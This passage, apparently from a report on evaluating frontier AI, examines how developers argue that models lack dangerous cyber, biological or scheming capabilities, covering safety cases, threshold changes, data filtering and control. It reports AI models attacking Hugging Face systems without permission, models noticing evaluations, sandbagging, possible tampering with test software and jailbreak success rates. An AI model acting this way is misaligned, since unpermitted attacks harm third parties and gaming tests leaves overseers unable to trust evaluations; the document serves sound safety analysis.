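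OpenAI therefore acted before it had decided how to classify Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary, but gave it as one reason for strengthening safeguards at every stage of training. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at the Critical level, the first time OpenAI had done so for any model.

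Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. During this test, Astra discovered two previously unreported flaws and used them in an attack. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser after the browser opened a web page file, and it gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

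Even with these successes, OpenAI had to make a judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the company described attacks on only a few. If OpenAI is wrong, the result is some unnecessary protection and delay.

### The safeguards need negative results too

A developer that adds safeguards has to show that they work, instead of showing that the dangerous ability is absent. Much of the evidence that they work is failed attacks.

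OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI backs up the refusals with classifiers and account monitoring, but the refusal rate alone could not justify the release.

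OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to touch, as other OpenAI models had done to Hugging Face. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in that incident and left tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but even after 100 tests without an attempt, the true rate could be as high as 3 percent at 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three. OpenAI cautions that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions.

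Anthropic relies on a similar result for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model says that Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". This does not show that no such jailbreak exists, and Anthropic has temporarily set its cyber safeguards to block more than they otherwise would. According to Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026), the company also says that the model often seems to suspect it is under evaluation, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic says that designing tests to catch every flaw before release is an unsolved problem.

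### Anthropic's claim about novel weapons

Anthropic still claims that one dangerous capability, CB-2, is absent. It divides chemical and biological risks into CB-1, which covers known weapons, and CB-2, which covers new ones. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few experts worldwide whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to design, test and spread a new agent.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It says the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The negative conclusion about CB-2 therefore depends on the evidence about Mythos 5.1, which is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 1 September.

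Experts in biology and chemistry tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with that model's help. They rated the help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, but with only three chemists, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of such chemists who would is 63 percent.

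In another exercise, with less reassuring results, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, its partner in the exercise, both concluded that generalists using the model largely overcame their lack of specialist expertise.

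This points towards CB-2, since the threshold is about replacing specialists. But the exercise was small. Even if the two specialist teams had finished first and second, that would happen by chance one time in ten. The exercise also went no further than a written plan, and a plant pathologist with a PhD is not necessarily one of the few world-leading specialists in the definition.

Anthropic also had some of its science fellows try to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm with the model's help. The model contributed a lot to the design, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in laboratory protocols and operational planning. Across the exercises, testers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that were guesses. The model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design.

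### From the results to the verdict

None of these tests directly measures whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic infers that the model could not, because it lacks original ideas and strategic judgement and makes mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. A team without such a specialist would not notice the mistakes, so it would still need one. This is a better argument than a low score alone because it explains why the project would fail.

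It does assume that the team's existing members could not make up for the weaknesses. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, and that the model readily revised its plans when they did. A well-resourced team might employ several people who can challenge it this way, even if none of them is among the best in the world.

The argument also assumes that the weaknesses belong to the released model and were not caused by the test conditions. Most testers used an earlier version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic saw some of the same weaknesses in the final model but says they may be more pronounced in the earlier version. If so, the tests understated what the final model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

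Anthropic also had two automated tests for CB-2, both about predicting or designing biological sequences. In one, on RNA, it compared models with 57 people it had told to spend no more than two to three hours. The model had one million tokens, which cost about $50 at the price of the public version, Fable 5.1. That budget may be fair for a comparison with the people, but the threat model concerns a well-resourced team, which could spend thousands of times as much.

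Anthropic reasoned differently about known weapons, treating Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities despite a negative result on one test. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on virology questions with images, where experts average 0.22. The negative result came from a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by DNA suppliers. The model met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, too few to reach even the mark for "low concern". Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work.

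Anthropic treated a few weaknesses in the model as enough to rule out CB-2. That inference is valid only if every route to a novel weapon requires the abilities the model lacks. Anthropic partly settles this by definition, because it describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to developing such weapons.

### A threshold that moved

That definition dates from 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that the earlier wording focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic presented the new wording as a clarification, but the blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it is strictly harder for a model to meet, since other kinds of significant help no longer count. He also doubts that a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle that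 matters.

The threshold's wording probably affected a verdict soon afterwards. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If the threshold were defined by significant help, that assessment would be hard to distinguish from a positive finding. A reader who sees only that a model has "not reached CB-2" could easily conclude that it would be of little use to such actors.

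The verdict matters less than it might seem, because Anthropic applied the same expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5 as to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections are already in place. This is sensible for the public version, but it gives less reassurance about vetted users who receive a version with looser safeguards, or about anyone who steals the weights.

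### Comparing each model with the last

Anthropic often infers that a model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing it with an earlier model. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) concludes overall that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not reach its threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test. In July, Anthropic described Opus 5's research abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5.

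The inference from a reference model to a new one is fairly strong when the new model is weaker on everything relevant, as Sonnet 5 appeared to be. It also lets Anthropic skip expensive trials that are unlikely to change the assessment. But any mistake about the reference model carries over to the new one. The CB-2 verdict on Opus 5.5 depends on its closeness to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's gains over Mythos 5 as modest, but the verdict on Mythos 5 was itself "much less clear".

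Small differences can also add up. Suppose the danger begins 20 percent above a reference model, and each new model is 5 percent better than the last. Each comparison with the previous model shows only a modest change, but the fourth new model is 22 percent better than the reference and past the danger threshold. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing every model with the threshold itself, and Anthropic partly does this when it checks whether the old weaknesses remain.

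A comparison of abilities can also overlook cost and speed. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi accepts that a model similar to Mythos 5 should receive a similar verdict, if someone has confirmed that halving the price and increasing the speed makes no difference. He also complains that models now score at or near the maximum on all of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the verdicts depend on general impressions.

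On AI research, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and it judged Opus 5.5 far from replacing its researchers. It described external testing as consistent with these conclusions. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It calls its evaluation preliminary and says the evaluation was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic did not disclose a comparable outside assessment for the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1.

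### What the critics want

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, criticises the policies behind these verdicts. The paper, part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dated December 2023 to March 2025. Its main objection is that the companies treat measured ability as actual ability. Tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, but the policies use it as an upper bound.

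They illustrate this by adding the missing words to the companies' sentences. Google DeepMind wrote about protections for models that pose severe risks, and their revision refers instead to models that the company *assesses* to pose such risks. The original wording does not account for a dangerous model that passes the tests.

Collman and colleagues also found a gap in Anthropic's list. The company's March 2025 policy required a compelling case that no threat model outside its evaluations carried substantial risk, but it left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand the risk well enough. They argue that poor understanding of a danger is a reason to assign it more uncertainty and does not justify leaving it out.

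Anthropic has since begun to test for this risk. On a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored in the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and its targets were simulated people. That is a fair description of the test, but Anthropic still has not ruled out the ability, just as it could not rule out the biological abilities of Opus 4.

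Collman and colleagues propose that each developer publish a numerical estimate of the total risk it causes, including the risk from dangers that nobody has listed, and name the level at which it would stop. They expect people to dispute the numbers and regard that as the purpose of publishing them. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case preferred words because they considered numbers too subjective. Both have a point, but a stated probability would at least show whether "not CB-2" means a 1 percent chance of being wrong or a 30 percent chance.

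Anthropic's policy has changed since that critique. According to hugobowne's notes (*Section 2*), the February 2026 version puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the claims that its argument about misaligned models depends on. Developers had often left this premise about completeness implicit. Stating it lets others challenge it, though it doesn't make the premise easier to prove.

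### What public bodies ask for

International reviews, such as the Singapore Consensus, have been more cautious than the companies. The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. It attributes this partly to models becoming better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests.

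The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires some of this caution from developers who sign it. They can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that goes beyond test results and justifies why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

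The code normally requires independent outside evaluation too. One exception is for a model that is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. The developer can show this partly with benchmark scores no higher than the earlier model's. Sonnet 5 would probably fit this exception more easily than Opus 5.5, which matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but it does not require an outside audit.

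Neither set of rules requires a developer to prove that a capability is absent. The EU code comes closest to what Barnett and Thiergart recommend, because it requires the developer to state and defend the assumptions that connect the tests to the decision.

### How long a negative result lasts

Even if a model's weights stay the same after release, better tools, like the improved note-handling in the V8 experiments, can change what people can do with it. A negative result therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a list of events that would make it unreliable.

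Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and expects to publish a full risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 report covers its models as of 15 July. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten weeks after that date and still referred to the August report for its overall assessment of misalignment risk. Under the EU code, developers must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

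A negative result can become outdated within six months. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, found that the best leading model scored 0.50 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard conditions. An evaluator who had concluded in March that leading models lacked this ability would have been right about those models, but not about GPT-6 Astra.

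ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous capability, and a rise this steep may be unusual. But OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for cyber capability about seven months after its first High. In its August report, Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

The right interval between reviews depends on the margin of safety. Suppose the length of the longest task a developer's best model can handle doubles every four months. If a dangerous project takes four times as long as that task does now, new models will be capable of it after eight months, so a review every six months would come in time. If the project takes only twice as long, they will be capable of it after four months, before the review.

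Testing at fixed intervals also misses changes that a developer makes on purpose. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 partly because of the model's poor technical calibration, such as its optimistic plans and guessed doses. Anthropic says it is "actively pursuing remedies" for this weakness. If it succeeds, that reason will not apply to the next model, and Anthropic should reassess CB-2 then, however recently it tested the last model.

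## What evidence beyond test results can support a claim of absence?

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of testing long before anyone evaluated a language model. Certification rules for commercial airplanes require that a catastrophic failure not be expected during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. Airplanes of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights in total, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the rate can be no more than about one failure in a billion hours.

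Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot demonstrate such a low failure rate in software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that treating the software as a black box requires more testing than is practical, and that modelling part of its internal structure does too. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini observe that engineers often cannot demonstrate that they have met such requirements, even where they might be able to meet them.

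### One failure in a billion hours

Suppose a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it will run for another $m$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

If a system has run for $n$ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another $n$ hours without failure is only 50 percent. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses this result to show how much testing would be needed. Even a 50 percent chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than a century. By the rule of three, 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours would take three times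 as long.

Testing for a rate of one in 1,000 is feasible, but the tests must be a random sample of real use, the grading must be correct, and the future must resemble the past. Bloomfield and Rushby speculate that claims about existential risk from AI might require a rate of one in a trillion.

Aircraft meet their standard because engineers also examine how they are designed and built. The engineers first identify hazards and write requirements that remove or reduce them. They then check that the specifications meet the requirements, that the finished system meets the specifications, and that anything extra, such as the unused part of a software library, does no unacceptable harm. They keep critical parts small and separate from the rest, and no single fault may cause a catastrophe. After an incident, regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in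 2019.

This work gives engineers reasons to think that few faults remain, so testing has to establish much less. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand current AI well enough for this, because its internal workings are opaque and are produced experimentally through training. Other evidence has to make up for some of that missing understanding.

### How prior evidence changes what a test shows

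Conservative Bayesian inference combines such evidence with failure-free tests. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can justify. The conservative version requires only partial beliefs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an engineer who is 80 percent confident that a robot will have no catastrophic failure in a certain state. The method then gives the result for the least favourable prior that fits the stated beliefs.

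Suppose an evaluator has a justified confidence $\theta$ that a model completely lacks an ability and would never pass a test of it. The claim is that the model's success rate is at most $b$. The least favourable prior puts all the remaining probability just above $b$, because a model there violates the claim but is as likely as possible to fail every test. After $n$ failed tests, the evaluator's confidence in the claim is therefore at least

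$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

The table applies this to a model that fails all 50 infrastructure challenges.

| Prior confidence that the ability is wholly absent | Confidence that the rate is at most 5% | Confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 10% |
| 50% | 93% | 51% |
| 80% | 98% | 81% |
| 95% | 99.6% | 95% |

With good prior evidence, 50 tests support a strong claim about a 5 percent rate. They add almost nothing to a claim about a rate of one in 1,000, so confidence after the tests is nearly the same as before.

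By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, engineers who are 95 percent confident that a system has no faults, and who then see it run for $n$ hours without failing, can expect about another $10n$ hours without failure. The worst-case calculation puts the chance of this at 96 percent or more, compared with 9 percent if they know only that the system ran for $n$ hours without failing. But their prior confidence alone already gave a 95 percent chance of no failure over any period, so nearly all the assurance about the next $10n$ hours comes from the work that justified that confidence rather than from the test.

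*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to self-driving cars, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends it to tests that may not be independent. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), a prior that is cautious for one claim can be too optimistic for another. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the worst-case calculation for each claim. The evaluator also has to justify $\theta$, which is the hard part for a capable AI model.

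### Removing hazardous material from the training data

A developer may have good reason to believe that a model lacks some knowledge if its training data left out the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology that could help in making weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered data for one model and data filtered to remove this material for the others.

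The simplest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase. For the last part of training, a less strict version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that could restore the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training required.

The team tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent of these questions right, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no decline.

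The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. This evidence is unusually useful for an inability claim because it specifies how much retraining the claim allows for. It also offers an explanation for the model's failures other than sandbagging, since a model can't hide knowledge it never acquired.

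O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, because the WMDP material cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When a prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous material. Circuit breaking blocked these answers, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues add that if an attacker can find the text with a search tool, the model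 may offer little that the attacker could not get by searching directly.

The experiment used small models that could not compete with other open models of their size, and it measured factual recall, not whether anyone could carry out an attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxic behaviour. Filtering is probably also less promising for the infrastructure attack, because writing exploits draws on ordinary programming skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers filtering effective against some capabilities, but warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality.

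### Examining a model's internal workings

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that DeepMind's tests could not distinguish a model that lacked situational awareness from one that had it but did not act on it. The reviewers note that DeepMind did not examine the model's internal states, which might have helped tell the two models apart.

Such methods can uncover a hidden ability. In the eleven password-locked models described earlier, intervening in the models' internal activity recovered the ability as well as further training did. O'Brien and colleagues used a similar attack on their filtered models, adjusting the activity in several layers to make the models answer correctly. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models could not compare the options. They suspect that it improved the models'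 guessing and did not uncover any knowledge of biology.

An examination that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds something. Circuit breaking aims to erase all linearly encoded information about hazardous material, the kind a simple statistical method could read from a model's activity. An evaluator using such a method might therefore find nothing in a treated model. Yet when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned treated models on ordinary Wikipedia text containing no hazardous biology, the protection rapidly stopped working, which shows that the models had retained the knowledge in a form that was easy to restore.

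A search of a model's internals therefore needs a positive control, just as a behavioural test does. The unfiltered, filtered and circuit-broken models could serve as one, because researchers know how each was trained. An evaluator could check whether a method finds the knowledge in the unfiltered model, finds none in the filtered model, and indicates that the circuit-broken model can easily recover it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) similarly proposes checking the internal representations of biology models for harmful knowledge, even after developers have filtered the training data. O'Brien and colleagues say that little research has examined what ignorance looks like inside a model, and they released their models partly to support such research.

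### Limits on tools and access

A developer can also prevent harm by restricting what a model can reach. For example, a model trained on data filtered to remove certain biology cannot look up that material without a search tool. This supports only the narrower claim that the model cannot do the task where those restrictions hold.

The difference matters to anyone who buys a model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company, RobotCorp, that makes robots which work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software, and hopes to rely on DeepMind's safety case. But that case assumed the oversight in place at Google. Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind's "inability case" was therefore actually a control case, and a customer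 who gets the model does not get Google's oversight with it. DeepMind was also concerned with far larger harms than RobotCorp's limit of $10 million in losses or a single death.

RobotCorp's draft case relies mainly on controls, including physical limits on the robots that no code can override, safety monitors independent of the software, and several checks on the agent's code before it enters a product. Physical limits are especially useful because engineers can verify them without understanding the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend more generally that simple, well-understood components guard the unpredictable ones.

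The claim in the draft covers one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until the company has tested the new combination. Barrett and colleagues had no evidence yet that the new controls would work. They also note that one restriction was only a company policy, so forbidden use might go undetected. Even a technical barrier can fail against a capable model, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If the weights are public, the developer has no control over tools or permissions.

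### Records of use after release

Safe operation can become evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a procedure called bootstrapping, in which engineers initially seek confidence only for the first year, when few copies are in service. If those copies will run for a total of 100,000 hours that year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough, given strong prior assurance. The first year of safe operation then supports the claim for the second year, and so on as the fleet grows.

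The safety researcher Philip Koopman criticises bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it needs justified prior confidence, and they accept that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bootstrapping also requires future use to resemble past use, and software updates and new kinds of attack can make the two differ.

A record of use without observed harm is evidence that a dangerous capability is absent only if people tried to use the capability and someone would have noticed a success. Suppose a company records a million relevant uses and sees no harm. If its monitors catch every case, the rule of three bounds the harm rate at 3 in a million. If they catch one case in ten, the bound is 3 in 100,000. If only 200 of the uses were serious attempts at an attack, the bound on the success rate of those attempts is 1.5 percent, even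 with perfect monitoring. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer may have no record of how they use it.

Records are more useful for learning from near misses. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. They caution against learning from failures where a single one would be catastrophic or irreversible, but the same monitoring can give early warning before a system reaches that stage.

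### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim, and a safety case has to show how the claims fit together. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, builds the case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings, and an argument derives that claim from more detailed ones. The lowest-level claims rest directly on observations or measurements. Every step also needs a side-claim explaining why the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one.

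In the infrastructure example, the top claim might be that a model offered through a monitored service cannot raise a novice to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Two lower claims could support it. The first is that every feasible attack by a novice requires finding a software flaw, and the second is that the model cannot find such flaws with the service's tools. The tests provide evidence about the second claim, but the first is a completeness premise and needs separate evidence.

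Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. One defeater here is that the model might help the novice trick an employee into revealing a password. The developer could answer it with evidence, narrow the top claim, or change the system. Assurance 2.0 evaluates whether the finished case has a valid argument with well-justified steps, whether it survives the defeaters, and whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

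Barrett and colleagues listed 18 defeaters for their RobotCorp case. One was that nobody had derived the target in the top claim, a probability of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months. Because so much was unresolved, they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls and the evidence.

An argument can also seem more coherent than the facts justify. Barrett and colleagues tell reviewers to check whether a case leaves out awkward facts, or is consistent only because it draws the boundary of the system too narrowly.

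Safety engineers want assurance of the process as well as the product, meaning evidence about how an organisation builds, tests and manages a system. In *Lessons from External Review*, the reviewers give four reasons why test results for a model are not enough without it:

- Developers update models between major releases, and results for one version do not automatically apply to the next.
- The testing software may be faulty, or a model used inside the company may be able to alter it.
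- Commercial pressure may lead the company to weaken the oversight that the case assumes.
- The people who run the tests may lack the necessary skills, or may work in a culture that discourages them from reporting problems.

Process evidence supports a claim of absence indirectly, by giving reasons to trust the other evidence. In conventional engineering, it also provides much of the justification for high prior confidence that a system has no faults. Process evidence is needed more when AI helps produce the other evidence. For example, RobotCorp's agent might write the tests for its own code. Barrett and colleagues would give such tests no weight until someone had independently confirmed the results.

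### Evidence that shares a flaw

If two independent findings each cut the odds of danger tenfold, together they cut them a hundredfold. But multiplying the reductions is a serious error when both findings depend on the same doubtful proxy.

A flaw shared by several tests limits the evidence they can provide together, just as a missing tool that affects every trial limits the evidence from repeating one test. The table assumes that a safe model always produces a negative result and that a dangerous model does so 10 percent of the time on each test. It shows how much negative results reduce the odds of danger, depending on how much of that 10 percent comes from a shared flaw.

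| Chance that a shared flaw hides the ability | One test | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 1% | 10-fold | 55-fold | 93-fold |
| 5% | 10-fold | 19-fold | 20-fold |
| 9% | 10-fold | 11-fold | 11-fold |

A single test looks equally good in every row. In the last row, almost all of its errors come from the shared flaw, so a second and third test add almost no evidence. An evaluator who started from even odds and assumed the tests were independent would estimate the risk after two tests at 1 percent, when it is about 8 percent.

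DeepMind's argument, which forms part of Barrett and colleagues' case, requires the model to lack only one of two abilities, stealth or situational awareness. Its conclusion would therefore survive if one of the two findings were wrong. But both findings rest on the same method, proxy evaluation, and both could be wrong if it fails to bring out the model's abilities. Barrett and colleagues rate this defeater as high in severity.

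The tests behind one of the findings also overlapped. According to *Lessons from External Review*, nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If each independent test halved the odds that the model had the capability, three would cut those odds by a factor of eight, compared with 2,048 for eleven.

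Different kinds of evidence help only if they can fail for different reasons. RobotCorp's draft calls for several automated tools to check the agent's code, but Barrett and colleagues point out that if the tools miss the same defects, together they catch no more than one would alone. They propose measuring how much the missed defects overlap, and they exclude any tool the agent helped build.

The biology experiments have a similar weakness, even though they combine filtering, fine-tuning and testing. O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of suspicious words from the WMDP collection of papers, used the same collection for the fine-tuning attack, and measured the results mainly with WMDP questions. If the people who compiled WMDP overlooked a dangerous topic, the filter could leave it in the training data, the attack would not target it, and the questions would not cover it, so all three lines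 of evidence would look reassuring. A developer could check for this by asking biologists who had not worked on WMDP to list dangerous topics themselves and test the filtered model on those.
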